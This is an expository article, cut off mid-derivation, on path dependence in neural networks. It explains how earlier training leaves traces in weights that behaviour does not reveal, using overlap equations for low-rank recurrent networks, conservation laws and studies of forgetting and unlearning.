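# Path dependence in neural networks: detecting traces of earlier training in the weights

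## What counts as a trace of earlier training

Path dependence in neural networks means that the end state of training depends on the route the training took, as well as on the starting weights and the final task. Suppose two identical networks are trained on different tasks, then given the same final training until they produce practically the same answers. Any measurable difference that remains between them because of the earlier tasks is a trace. Neuroscientists are interested in traces as a possible form of memory that does not affect behaviour. Traces also matter to machine-learning researchers who retrain a model to remove an ability and want to know whether it is really gone.

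A neural network is a function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds up the results, and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent works out which way a small change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. In a recurrent network, the units also feed back into one another, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next, and the network can hold a value over time. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) studies traces of earlier training in low-rank recurrent networks, whose internal connections are built from a few pairs of vectors. These networks are simple enough that equations can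 describe how training changes them.

### Many weight settings, one function

A network with two weights can show how a trace is possible. The network multiplies its input x by b and then by a, so its output is y = a·b·x. The output equals x when (a, b) is (2, 0.5), when it is (1, 1), and for every other pair on the curve a·b = 1. Any loss that depends only on outputs is therefore the same for all these pairs.

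Now suppose that one copy of this network learns to triple its input, another copy learns to halve it, and both then learn to return the input unchanged. The last task settles the product a·b at 1. It leaves open where on the curve each copy comes to rest. Retraining therefore fixes the behaviour but not always the weights. (Not always, because the two copies may still end at the same point: the rule that updates the weights can tie a and b together even where the loss does not.)

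The networks with weights (a, b) = (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) compute the same thing now, because both have slope ab = 1, but they would respond differently to the next round of training. Raising a by 0.1 increases the slope of the first network by 0.05 and the slope of the second by 0.1.

Larger networks have this kind of slack in many directions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule for units whose activation function σ satisfies σ(αz) = α·σ(z) for every positive α. Multiplying all of such a unit's incoming weights and its bias by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's function unchanged. Going from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) is the case α = 2. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter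 Spaces* (2025), symmetries like these account for much of the freedom that large networks have at a given loss. The swaps make raw weights harder to compare, since two networks can look far apart only because similar units are in a different order. Starting both networks from identical weights makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### Three places where history can show

Earlier training can leave traces in a network's behaviour, such as its error rate or which inputs it gets wrong. It can also leave traces in the activations, which are the values the internal units take when the network processes an input. Traces can also remain in the weights without affecting the output at all.

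An example of the last case is a weight on an input that is zero throughout the final task. The weight has no effect on any activation or output during that task. Its gradient is proportional to that input, so plain gradient descent never changes it, and it keeps the value it had after the earlier task. Ger and Barak look for less obvious traces in overlaps, which are scaled inner products of a network's weight vectors. Some overlaps have no effect on the output.

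Agreement in one of these places implies little about the others. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can match in function but differ in their internal representations, and that the reverse can happen too. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) shows a similar effect from training order. Mutlu trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights. One member of each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then trained on all ten digits. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two members' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and both were at least 97%.

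Mutlu compared the activations using 1 minus their centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. The score would have been 0 if the effect of earlier training had vanished, but the matched pairs averaged 0.139. They also disagreed on about 3% of individual images, so their behaviour had not fully converged either. Two networks can be equally accurate without computing the same function, and much of the literature on "behaviourally matched" networks matches them only on accuracy.

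Earlier training can also leave a trace outside the network, because most training programs keep running averages of past gradients and use them in the next step. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish this optimizer state, and the order of the data, from path dependence in the weights themselves, where applying update A and then update B produces different weights than applying B and then A. Optimizer state is usually short-lived. By their formula, a gradient's influence halves every log(0.5)/log(β) steps, where β is the decay rate of the average. For β = 0.9, the value in Mutlu's experiment, that is about seven steps. Mutlu also reset the optimizer before the common phase and gave both networks the same batches in the same order, so only the weights could carry the difference forward.

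### Losing a task does not mean losing its trace

When a network that has learned task A is trained on task B, its performance on A often collapses, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A's influence can remain in the weights after this collapse, because changes in a small part of a network can make it fail at a task. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the layers near the output change most during the second task, while many of the early layers stay stable. When they reset the late layers to their values from the end of the first task, accuracy on that task rose markedly. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a related pattern inside individual layers, where many of the strongest directions in the weights from earlier tasks persist as new ones appear.

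*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration. Luo and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial grammar, one version of which gave each symbol six interchangeable expansions, and then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six. The share of deleted expansions in the models' output quickly fell from about one half to nearly zero. But over the same period, the models' internal activations on contexts containing a deleted expansion barely changed, and the models still predicted well from those contexts. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. In a second experiment, they trained a model on English and French and then on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100, and its internal representation of French deteriorated only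 afterwards.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a network. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class of images from a classifier by several methods and compared the results with networks trained from scratch without that class. One method, SCRUB, brought accuracy on the removed class to exactly 0%, the same as in the networks that had never seen it. Its internal activations on those images still differed, with a similarity of 0.517 to those of the networks trained without the class, compared with 0.800 for another network trained the same way. Low similarity can come from damage done during removal as well as from a residue of the removed class. Another method scored 0.017, but it had also cut accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep to about 28%.

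Accuracy that can be recovered on an earlier task may not be a trace of training on that task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained one network on a sequence of 19 image tasks and a second on the same sequence with one task left out. Freezing the first network and training only a new output layer recovered much of the accuracy it had lost on that task, but by the end of the sequence the second network did almost equally well on it. Most of what seemed to survive from the task was something the other tasks had also taught. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated one of their measurements on another set of images and also found that recoverable accuracy soon dropped to its level before training on the task. However, in *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a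 linear remapping of the activations restored most, but not all, of the accuracy on an earlier task.

Hess and colleagues measured accuracy on the old task, so their test would miss a trace that does not affect that accuracy. Their objection still applies to anyone who finds old information in a network and calls it a trace without checking for the same information in a network that lacks that training history.

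### Two training protocols

In the A–B–A protocol, an experimenter trains a network on task A, then on B, then on A again, and compares the two A solutions to see whether training on B left a trace. For example, *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) applies this sequence to trainable electrical networks. The loss on task A was 0.092 after the first phase, 0.343 after training on B, and 0.119 after the return to A. The higher final loss could be a lasting effect of B, or the second A phase may have needed more steps, and the losses alone are not enough to determine which. Even identical losses would not have shown that the weights had returned to their earlier values, because different weights, such as (2, 0.5) and (1, 1), can give the same loss. Ger and Barak therefore use the protocol to compare the weights, using the overlaps.

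A weakness of A–B–A as a test of history is that the second A solution has had more total training than the first, so any slow change that happens regardless of the task will show up as a difference. The A/B→C protocol avoids this by giving both networks two phases of training. The networks start with identical weights. One trains on task A and the other on task B, then both train on task C. The experimenter then checks whether anything in the networks still reveals which task came first. In Ger and Barak's version, task A is to hold a value in memory, task B is to accumulate noisy evidence, and task C is to imitate the output of a fixed third network.

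The networks need to share a last task, because otherwise a network trained on A and then B would differ from one trained on B and then A mainly in being better at whichever task it learned last. In Mutlu's variant, both networks train on A and B, in opposite orders, before the shared task. This isolates the effect of order, whereas A/B→C tests the effect of training on A rather than B.

### Reading history with a probe

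A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained to predict some fact from numbers inside a network. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability. Because the probe is so simple, its success suggests that the information was already present in those numbers in an accessible form.

Probes on activations and probes on weights do rather different jobs. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, put probes on activations. They trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched them to another, for instance from German to French. After the switch, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about what the system managed with the audio shuffled (25.4%). They then froze the networks and trained a probe on each layer to identify German speech sounds. In the early layers the probes did better on these networks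 than on networks that had only ever learned French. Networks that had begun with English also had some advantage, so part of the effect came from features that related languages share. The remainder is better evidence for a trace of German in particular. (Those networks also relearned German faster than networks without the history, an effect known as savings.)

In Ger and Barak's twin experiment, each example for the probe is an entire network. The inputs are the network's overlaps, and the label is the task it learned first. With only 20 networks, ten with each history, some rule could easily separate the two groups by accident, so accuracy on the networks used for fitting would prove little. Ger and Barak therefore fitted the probe on 16 networks and measured its accuracy on the other four, called the held-out accuracy, repeating this over 50 random splits. Guessing gives 50% because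 the two histories are equally common, and only accuracy reliably above this chance level counts as evidence that the overlaps contain information about which task came first. Accuracy at chance does not prove that there is no trace, since the information may take a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

### Two expectations

Extended common training may not remove the differences left by earlier training, even though both networks face the same loss. Mutlu extended the common phase to 50,000 updates for five pairs of networks. The average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, with a mean accuracy gap of 0.18 percentage points. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference grows, but it clearly was not shrinking over that period. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, likewise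 found that networks with different early tasks kept changing along directions set by their own early learning, even on identical later data. The slow decay of an old ability that Luo and colleagues observed does not establish convergence, because a model that has lost its French may still differ from the one that training on English alone would have produced.

Quantities that the final task leaves unconstrained can still lose their traces of earlier training, although the other expectation is that those traces survive. Ger and Barak make a conjecture close to that expectation: quantities that determine the output must converge, apart from any freedom the task allows, while quantities with no effect on the output can keep distinct values. The weight on an input that is always zero fits this conjecture. The pair (a, b) is harder to classify. The final task can be solved anywhere on the curve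 a·b = 1, but training changes both weights on the way there, and the update rule determines where they arrive. Noise in the updates can then move them along the curve after the loss has stopped falling.

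## Sort the weight quantities into those that affect the output and those that do not

In the two-weight network y = a·b·x, the product a·b determines the output, while the sum a² + b² affects how fast that product changes in training. Let s = a·b, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to s. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, changes a at the rate −g·b and b at the rate −g·a, so s changes at the rate −(a² + b²)·g. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both give s = 1, but a² + b² is 4.25 for the first and 2 for the second, so the first network starts to learn a new value of s about twice as fast. Ger and Barak do the same sorting for recurrent networks with thousands of weights. They look for the few numbers that determine the output, then for the further numbers that determine how those few change.

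### Networks built from a few vectors

The connections inside a recurrent network of N units form an N × N matrix, whose entry (i, j) is the weight with which unit j drives unit i. In a rank-1 network, that entry equals uᵢ·vⱼ/N for two vectors u and v, so 2N numbers determine all N² weights. In a rank-R network, each entry is the sum of R such products. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) combines a low-rank part with random connections and predicts the dominant activity from the lengths and angles of the low-rank part's few vectors. Some older models already had a similar structure. For example, a Hopfield network, the classic model of associative memory, gains one rank-1 term for every item it stores.

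Ger and Barak leave out the random part and train the vectors themselves, so their networks keep the rank they start with. Ordinary training can change every connection, but some evidence suggests that it often makes low-rank changes anyway. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained unconstrained networks on three tasks from neuroscience, then replaced the total change in the recurrent weights with a rank-R approximation. A rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value. Only the change had low rank, though. The initial random connections still mattered, and shuffling them after training badly hurt performance unless they were very weak.

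Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out why this can happen in a linear network. When all the weights start small, the input and readout vectors turn towards each other, and the recurrent matrix grows along a rank-1 direction. When the weights start large, the network can fit its target with hardly any change to the recurrent matrix, so the rank-1 growth depends on the initial scale of the weights.

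Which weight quantities affect the output also depends on how much accuracy the task demands. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained agents to find a reward on a track by adding up their own speed over time. With only the five strongest rank-1 components of the recurrent matrix, an agent still earned more than 75% of rewards at familiar speeds. It needed at least 224 components to pass 99%, and more than 128 to cope properly with unfamiliar speeds, because the weak components corrected errors in the strong components' position estimate. A trace of earlier training could be in those weak components, which a rank-1 theory would leave out.

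### Four overlaps fix the output of a linear network

The rank-1 network has four trainable vectors with N entries each. The input x(t) enters through m, the recurrent connections use u and v, and the readout vector z turns the activity into an output. If h(t) is the vector of all N activities at time t, the linear version obeys

dh/dt = −h + u·(vᵀh)/N + m·x(t)

y(t) = (zᵀh)/N

where vᵀh is the inner product of v and h. Suppose the activity starts at zero. The input pushes it along m. The recurrent term pushes it along u, whatever h happens to be, because vᵀh is just a number. The term −h only shrinks what is already there. So the activity never leaves the plane that contains m and u, and two coordinates describe it completely:

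h(t) = p(t)·m + q(t)·u

*Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding result for any rank. It holds for networks of any finite size, without assumptions about the weight values.

Putting this form of h back into the equations leaves inner products of the weight vectors as the only coefficients. Let a two-letter name such as vm stand for a single number, the overlap (v₁m₁ + … + v_N·m_N)/N. Then

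dp/dt = −p + x

dq/dt = −q + vm·p + vu·q

y = zm·p + zu·q

The network has 4N weights, but its response to any input depends on them only through the visible overlaps of the linear network, zm, zu, vm and vu. Two networks with the same four values give the same outputs for every input, even if every individual weight differs.

### A visible overlap need not have one right value

Ger and Barak train the linear network on a filter task taken from Bordelon and colleagues. The network receives white noise and must output a fading sum of it, in which an input from t time units ago counts with weight k·e^(−ct). A filter of this kind is a leaky memory, with k setting its strength and c its rate of forgetting. Because the network is linear, its response to one brief pulse determines its response to everything else, and that response is

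(zm − zu·vm/vu)·e^(−t) + (zu·vm/vu)·e^(−(1−vu)t)

The target has one exponential, so the e^(−t) term has to vanish and the other term has to match in both size and decay rate. That gives

vu = 1 − c, zm = k, zu·vm = k·(1 − c)

In their main example, k = 1 and c = 0.2, so training must bring vu to 0.8, zm to 1 and the product zu·vm to 0.8. The pair (zu, vm) can take any values with that product, such as (0.8, 1) or (1.6, 0.5), so the possible pairs form a curve like the earlier a·b = 1, but within a larger network.

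No other task would separate zu from vm in this network, because its response depends on them only through their product. Doubling u and halving v doubles zu and halves vm but leaves every entry uᵢ·vⱼ/N of the connection matrix unchanged. Calling an overlap "visible" therefore means only that changing it alone changes the output. The task may still allow different values of that overlap, so a difference in zu between two retrained networks could be a trace even though zu is visible. Ger and Barak's conjecture makes an exception for this kind of freedom.

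### Learning depends on six more

Training adjusts the vectors, and the overlaps change as a result. Let g(zm) be the slope of the loss with respect to zm, and likewise for the other three, and let τ be training time, as opposed to the time t within a trial. The vector m affects the loss only through zm and vm. Gradient flow therefore moves it along z and v:

dm/dτ = −(1/N)·[g(zm)·z + g(vm)·v]

In the same way, z affects the loss only through zm and zu:

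dz/dτ = −(1/N)·[g(zm)·m + g(zu)·u]

The overlap zm changes because both of its vectors move. Adding the two contributions by the product rule gives

d(zm)/dτ = −(1/N)·[(mm + zz)·g(zm) + mu·g(zu) + zv·g(vm)]

Here mm is the overlap of m with itself, that is, its squared norm in the scaled sense, and zz is the same for z. The other three visible overlaps follow the same pattern. Together, the rate of change of the visible overlaps is −G times the loss gradient, where G is 1/N times this matrix:

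| Rate of change of | g(zm) | g(zu) | g(vm) | g(vu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zm | mm + zz | mu | zv | 0 |
| zu | mu | uu + zz | 0 | zv |
| vm | zv | 0 | mm + vv | mu |
| vu | 0 | zv | mu | uu + vv |

Each entry measures how much a weight change that moves one overlap also moves another. The overlaps zm and vu share no vector, so the entry that links them is zero. But zm and zu share z, so pushing z along m to raise zm also raises zu if m and u point in similar directions. This is why the entry that links them depends on mu. The factor 1/N affects only the speed of learning.

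The entries of this matrix depend only on mu, zv, mm, uu, vv and zz, not on any of the four visible overlaps. These six quantities are the invisible overlaps, and they play the same role as a² + b² in the two-weight network. For instance, lengthening the component of v at right angles to m and u raises vv without changing vm or vu. The outputs stay exactly the same, but vm and vu now respond more strongly to their own gradients.

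To predict learning over more than an instant, one also has to know how the invisible overlaps change. The product rule gives, for example,

d(mm)/dτ = −(2/N)·[zm·g(zm) + vm·g(vm)]

d(mu)/dτ = −(1/N)·[zu·g(zm) + zm·g(zu) + vu·g(vm) + vm·g(vu)]

Gradient flow moves each vector along some combination of the four vectors, so the rate of change of any inner product is a combination of inner products from the same set. Four vectors have only ten inner products (six between different vectors and four squared norms). The slopes g depend on the visible overlaps and the task. The ten equations therefore form a closed system, in which the present values of the ten overlaps determine all their later values.

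Ger and Barak simulated the filter task with a network of 500 units and therefore 2,000 trainable weights. The ten equations reproduced the network's loss curve and the paths of all ten overlaps. This is expected because the reduction is exact for gradient flow, which their small step size of 0.005 closely approximated.

They also compared this kind of learning with gradient descent applied directly to the four visible overlaps, as if those were the weights. When they drew every entry of the four vectors independently from a standard normal distribution, the squared norms were all close to 1, and mu and zv were close to 0. G is then nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and the two methods followed the same path at different speeds. Starting with mu above zero bent the path but led to the same solution. Starting with u much longer than v led to a different solution on the curve zu·vm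 = 0.8.

In that last case, an invisible overlap at the start of training helped determine the final values of visible overlaps. If an earlier task had changed the invisible overlap, it could in principle leave a trace in the visible ones during later training, wherever the later task does not fully determine their values.

### Saturating units make three of the six visible

A linear network cannot hold one of two values in memory indefinitely, because its activity fades, grows without limit or, at exactly vu = 1, stays wherever the input leaves it. For tasks that require such memory, Ger and Barak use a nonlinear network, in which each unit passes on φ(h) = erf(√π·h/2) instead of h. The error function erf is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. The factor √π/2 gives φ a slope of 1 at zero, so small activities behave as they do in the linear network.

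The activity still remains in the plane of m and u, because the recurrent input is still a multiple of u. That multiple is now the average of vᵢ·φ(p·mᵢ + q·uᵢ) over all units, which in general depends on every individual weight and cannot be written in terms of overlaps. Ger and Barak express it in terms of overlaps by assuming that the network is very large and that each unit's four weights (its entries in m, u, v and z) are a random draw from one joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

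The average over units then becomes an expected value, and a result known as Stein's lemma splits it in two. If v and h are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the expected value of v·φ(h) equals their covariance times the average slope of φ. The covariance is vm·p + vu·q, exactly the recurrent input of the linear network. The average slope, or gain, is

gain = (1 + πΔ/2)^(−1/2), with Δ = mm·p² + uu·q² + 2·mu·p·q

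Δ is the variance of activity across the units. When it is close to zero the gain is close to 1 and the network is practically linear. At Δ = 4 many units have saturated, and the gain has fallen to 0.37. The equations for the activity become

dq/dt = −q + gain·(vm·p + vu·q)

y = gain·(zm·p + zu·q)

while p obeys the same equation as before. Since the gain contains mm, uu and mu, these three now affect the output. The erf network has seven visible overlaps, and only zv, vv and zz remain invisible. The vectors v and z take readings from the activity, but the activity itself lies along m and u, so the lengths of v and z, and the angle between them, never enter the output.

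The simplest way to see uu become visible is to switch the input off and ask what value the network can hold. With p = 0, the activity stands still at a nonzero q only if gain·vu = 1. That requires vu to be greater than 1, and then

q = ±√(2·(vu² − 1)/(π·uu))

These two stable states, one for each sign, are the network's memory. With vu = 1.5 and zu = 1, the network holds an output of about ±0.59 if uu = 1, but only ±0.30 if uu = 4. In the linear network, uu had no effect on the output.

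The learning equation keeps its form, with a 7 × 7 matrix G in place of the 4 × 4 one. The full 10 × 10 matrix of coefficients for all ten overlaps is the same for both kinds of network, because it depends only on how overlaps are built from vectors. The networks differ in which entries of the loss gradient can be nonzero, with four in the linear case and seven in the erf case. For example, the bracket in the equation for zm gains the terms zu·g(mu) + 2·zm·g(mm) in the erf case.

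In the linear network, then, the coefficients for the visible overlaps are all invisible overlaps, and vice versa. In the erf network, visible overlaps also affect how fast visible overlaps change. Doubling u and halving v still leaves the connection matrix unchanged, whatever function the units apply to their inputs. In the erf network, this multiplies uu by four, doubles mu and zu, and halves vm, so even a task that specifies the network's entire response does not fix all seven visible overlaps individually.

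### What the Gaussian assumption costs

In the linear network, an "invisible" quantity has exactly no effect on the output, whatever the network's size. In the erf network, this depends on the Gaussian assumption and on N being large. Albertini and Sontag's *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* gives a reason to take this difference seriously. Consider a single unit with output a·φ(b·x), where φ is an odd function with a nonzero third derivative at zero, as erf has. Suppose another pair (a′, b′) gives the same output for every x. The slopes at x = 0 must match, so a·b = a′·b′. A linear unit requires only this condition, which a whole curve of pairs satisfies. Here the third derivatives must also match, so a·b³ = a′·b′³. If a·b is not zero, the only pairs that satisfy both conditions are (a, b) and (−a, −b).

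Albertini and Sontag prove that if two recurrent networks of this kind have generic weights and behave identically, their weights are the same, apart from reordering the units and flipping signs. The theorem may not cover a rank-1 matrix, because such a matrix is a special case. Rescaling u and v does not contradict the theorem, because it changes the vectors but not the connection weights.

In a rank-1 erf network, adding a random component to z at right angles to m and u raises zz but leaves zm and zu unchanged, so the output should not change in the large Gaussian limit. In a finite network, the output changes by the average over the units of that component times φ(h). This change is typically of order 1/√N, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 units with entries of order one. An experimenter who uses zz to detect a trace of earlier training in a modestly sized network should therefore check whether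 the outputs match as closely as expected from the theory.

Training can also break the assumption, because gradient descent does not guarantee that the weights keep their initial distribution. For example, the update to a unit's readout weight is proportional to the saturated activity φ(hᵢ), and a nonlinear function of a Gaussian quantity is not Gaussian. Ger and Barak tested this with 1,000 units on the flip-flop task, in which the network must remember the sign of the last input pulse. With a step size of 0.05, the weights stayed very close to Gaussian (their quantile plot had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the straight line expected for a Gaussian), and the loss predicted by the ten equations closely matched the simulated loss.

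With a step size of 0.5, the distributions lost their Gaussian shape and the reduced model no longer reproduced the network's output. The same happened with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step by running averages of that weight's own gradients. Ger and Barak later decode the first task from twin networks, which they produce by integrating the overlap equations directly. The assumption is then true by construction, so the experiment does not test whether it would have held otherwise.

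Other work suggests that small steps may not always be enough. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, studied large full-rank networks trained with noise and a penalty on large weights, and varied how strongly training reshaped the recurrent connections. With random connections, the input currents to the units were Gaussian. The more training restructured the connections, the further the currents moved towards non-Gaussian distributions that depended on the task. These networks are too different to refute the rank-1 theory, but the result suggests that the theory may well fail when training heavily restructures the connections. An earlier task that leaves a large trace might well cause such restructuring.

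The assumption also limits the choice of tasks. Beiran and colleagues show that when all units draw their weights from a single zero-mean Gaussian, the network can have at most two stable states at rest, whatever its rank, which is just enough for a one-bit flip-flop. To hold more values, the network needs several groups of units with different statistics, and each group then has its own gain. A single set of ten overlaps, averaged over all the units, would then no longer fully describe the network.

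### How the counts grow with rank

A rank-R network has 2R + 2 vectors: m, z, R vectors of type u and R of type v. Counting each pair once and each vector with itself gives (R + 1)(2R + 3) overlaps. In the linear network, the visible overlaps are those between a vector onto which activity is projected (z or one of the v's) and a vector along which activity can lie (m or one of the u's). There are R + 1 vectors of each kind, so (R + 1)² overlaps are visible. In an erf network, under the single-Gaussian assumption, the gain makes every overlap among m and the u's visible too.

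| Rank | Vectors | All overlaps | Visible, linear | Visible, erf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 16 | 26 |

None of these numbers depends on N. Ger and Barak also give the learning equation in a form that suits every rank. Let Q be the table of all overlaps, and let M be a table of the same size that holds the loss gradient in the visible positions and zeros elsewhere. Then

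dQ/dτ = −(1/N)·(M·Q + Q·M)

The equation reproduced the loss and the paths of all 21 overlaps when tested on a linear rank-2 network that learned to respond to a pulse with the damped oscillation e^(−0.3t)·cos(2t).

At higher rank, the output determines a smaller share of the quantities that affect it. At rank 1, one can multiply u by a constant and divide v by the same constant without changing the connection matrix. At rank R, one can mix the u's through any invertible R × R matrix and undo the mixing in the v's. This removes R² degrees of freedom from the (R + 1)² visible overlaps, so the behaviour of a linear network generically determines only 2R + 1 combinations of them (3 out of 4 at rank 1, 5 out of 9 at rank 2, and 21 out of 121 at rank 10). Two high-rank networks that behave identically could therefore differ in most of their visible overlaps. Whether earlier training can produce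 such differences depends on the update rule, because under gradient flow the freedom to rescale u and v comes with a conserved quantity, a function of the weights that no task can change.

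## Check for conserved quantities, which can rule a trace out

The two-weight network y = a·b·x has a conserved quantity, a² − b². The weight a changes at the rate −g·b and b at the rate −g·a, where g is the loss slope. So a² and b² both change at the rate −2·g·a·b, and their difference stays constant. This holds for any task, because the task affects only g, which cancels. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) use this network in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* as their first example of a conserved quantity, which they call a conservation law.

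Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, and for the starting weights (2, 0.5) its value is 3.75. If the network learns to triple its input, a·b must be 3, and the only positive weights that satisfy both conditions are about (2.33, 1.29). If it then learns to return its input unchanged, a·b must be 1, and the only positive solution is (2, 0.5). A second copy that first learns to halve its input moves to about (1.95, 0.26), then also returns to (2, 0.5) when it learns the last task. The two copies end up identical, although every point on the curve a·b = 1 solves that task.

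The networks (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) still learn at different speeds, but that difference comes from their starting weights. How fast the product a·b responds to training depends on a² + b², which equals √((a² − b²)² + 4·(a·b)²). The starting weights fix a² − b², so they and the present product together determine the speed. A difference between two networks that doesn't show in their outputs is therefore a trace only if earlier training caused it.

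One can look for conservation laws without training anything. Marcotte and colleagues show that a function is a conservation law if its gradient is at right angles to the gradient of every quantity through which the weights affect the loss. If the weights a and b affect the loss only through their product, then a² − b² is a conservation law, because its gradient (2a, −2b) has zero inner product with (b, a), the gradient of a·b.

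### A conserved matrix in the recurrent network

The linear rank-1 recurrent network has a similar law for every pair of units. For units i and j, let

Kᵢⱼ = zᵢ·zⱼ + vᵢ·vⱼ − mᵢ·mⱼ − uᵢ·uⱼ

When the loss has slope g(zm) with respect to zm, gradient flow moves z along m and m along z. By the product rule, this changes zᵢ·zⱼ at the rate −(1/N)·g(zm)·(mᵢ·zⱼ + zᵢ·mⱼ), and it changes mᵢ·mⱼ at the same rate. The two changes cancel in Kᵢⱼ. The slopes g(zu), g(vm) and g(vu) cancel in the same way, because each one links a vector with a plus sign to a vector with a minus sign. All these entries together form the N × N matrix

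K = zzᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ

which gradient flow keeps constant on every task. (The argument fails for the erf network, where the loss also depends on mm, uu and mu.)

Ger and Barak found this law while looking for a trace that did not appear. They ran the A–B–A protocol on a linear network of 500 units, with every starting weight drawn from a standard normal distribution. Task A was the filter with decay rate 0.2, and task B was the same filter with decay rate 0.4. Task A requires vu to be 0.8 and task B requires 0.6, so the network had to move away from its first solution and come back. They recorded the ten overlaps at the end of the first A phase (epoch 250) and again after the return to A (epoch 750).

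All ten overlaps returned to their earlier values. Ger and Barak had expected this of the visible overlaps, but not of the invisible ones, which the loss does not constrain. The entries of K that they sampled stayed constant throughout. They argue that K confines training to a surface set by the starting weights, so the invisible overlaps must return whenever the visible ones do.

### K alone does not force the return

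K contains far more than ten numbers, but most of them concern individual units. The ten overlaps are related to K only through its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its characteristic directions). At most four of these are nonzero, because K is built from four vectors. Ger and Barak express the same information as four scalar invariants, the simplest of which is zz + vv − mm − uu.

Ten overlaps minus four invariants leaves six dimensions. If the visible overlaps return to their old values, that fixes four of the six and leaves two free. The invisible overlaps cannot all vary independently, but the count does not rule out some variation in them.

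There is no further conservation law for losses that depend freely on the four visible overlaps, so an overlooked law cannot close this gap. With such losses, the recurrent network is equivalent, for this purpose, to a two-layer linear network with two inputs, two outputs and N hidden units. When the four weight vectors are linearly independent, the formula of Marcotte and colleagues gives 4N − 6 independent laws, and they prove that no others exist. The network has 4N weights, so these laws again leave six dimensions free.

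The loss of an actual recurrent network depends on zu and vm only through their product, which adds one more conserved quantity. Ger and Barak note that uu − vv stays constant in the filter task. The same is true for any task, because doubling u and halving v never changes the connection matrix. But the task now fixes only three combinations of visible overlaps instead of four, so subtracting five conserved quantities and three combinations from ten overlaps still leaves two dimensions.

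The same count for simpler linear networks, with typical starting weights, shows when conserved quantities are enough by themselves:

| Linear network | Overlaps | Invariants from K | Visible overlaps | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, one output | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two inputs, one output | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank-1 recurrent | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The first row is the two-weight network with many hidden units instead of one. *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) shows that, as in the two-weight network, the starting weights and the current product determine how fast the product changes during training. This holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights. For a rank-R recurrent network, the last column would be R·(R + 1), so the room for a trace grows roughly with the square of the rank.

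### Equal starting lengths remove the remaining freedom

The overlaps returned in Ger and Barak's experiment because of how the network started. When N is large and the starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the four vectors start almost exactly at right angles, and their scaled squared norms are all close to 1. In the limit of infinite N, the visible overlaps then determine the invisible ones from then on. This conclusion goes further than Ger and Barak's argument, but it follows from their equations.

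From here on, let M be the 2 × 2 matrix of visible overlaps, with rows (zm, zu) and (vm, vu), and let J be the matrix of the corresponding loss slopes. Let P be the matrix of overlaps among z and v, with rows (zz, zv) and (zv, vv), and let W be the matrix of overlaps among m and u, with rows (mm, mu) and (mu, uu). The ten overlap equations become

dM/dτ = −(1/N)·(P·J + J·W)

dP/dτ = −(1/N)·(M·Jᵀ + J·Mᵀ)

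dW/dτ = −(1/N)·(Mᵀ·J + Jᵀ·M)

At the start, P and W equal the identity matrix I, and M is zero. The claim is that at all later times

P = (I + M·Mᵀ)^(1/2) and W = (I + Mᵀ·M)^(1/2)

where the power 1/2 means the positive matrix square root. To verify it, define three error matrices:

E₁ = P² − M·Mᵀ − I

E₂ = W² − Mᵀ·M − I

E₃ = P·M − M·W

Differentiating them and substituting the equations above gives

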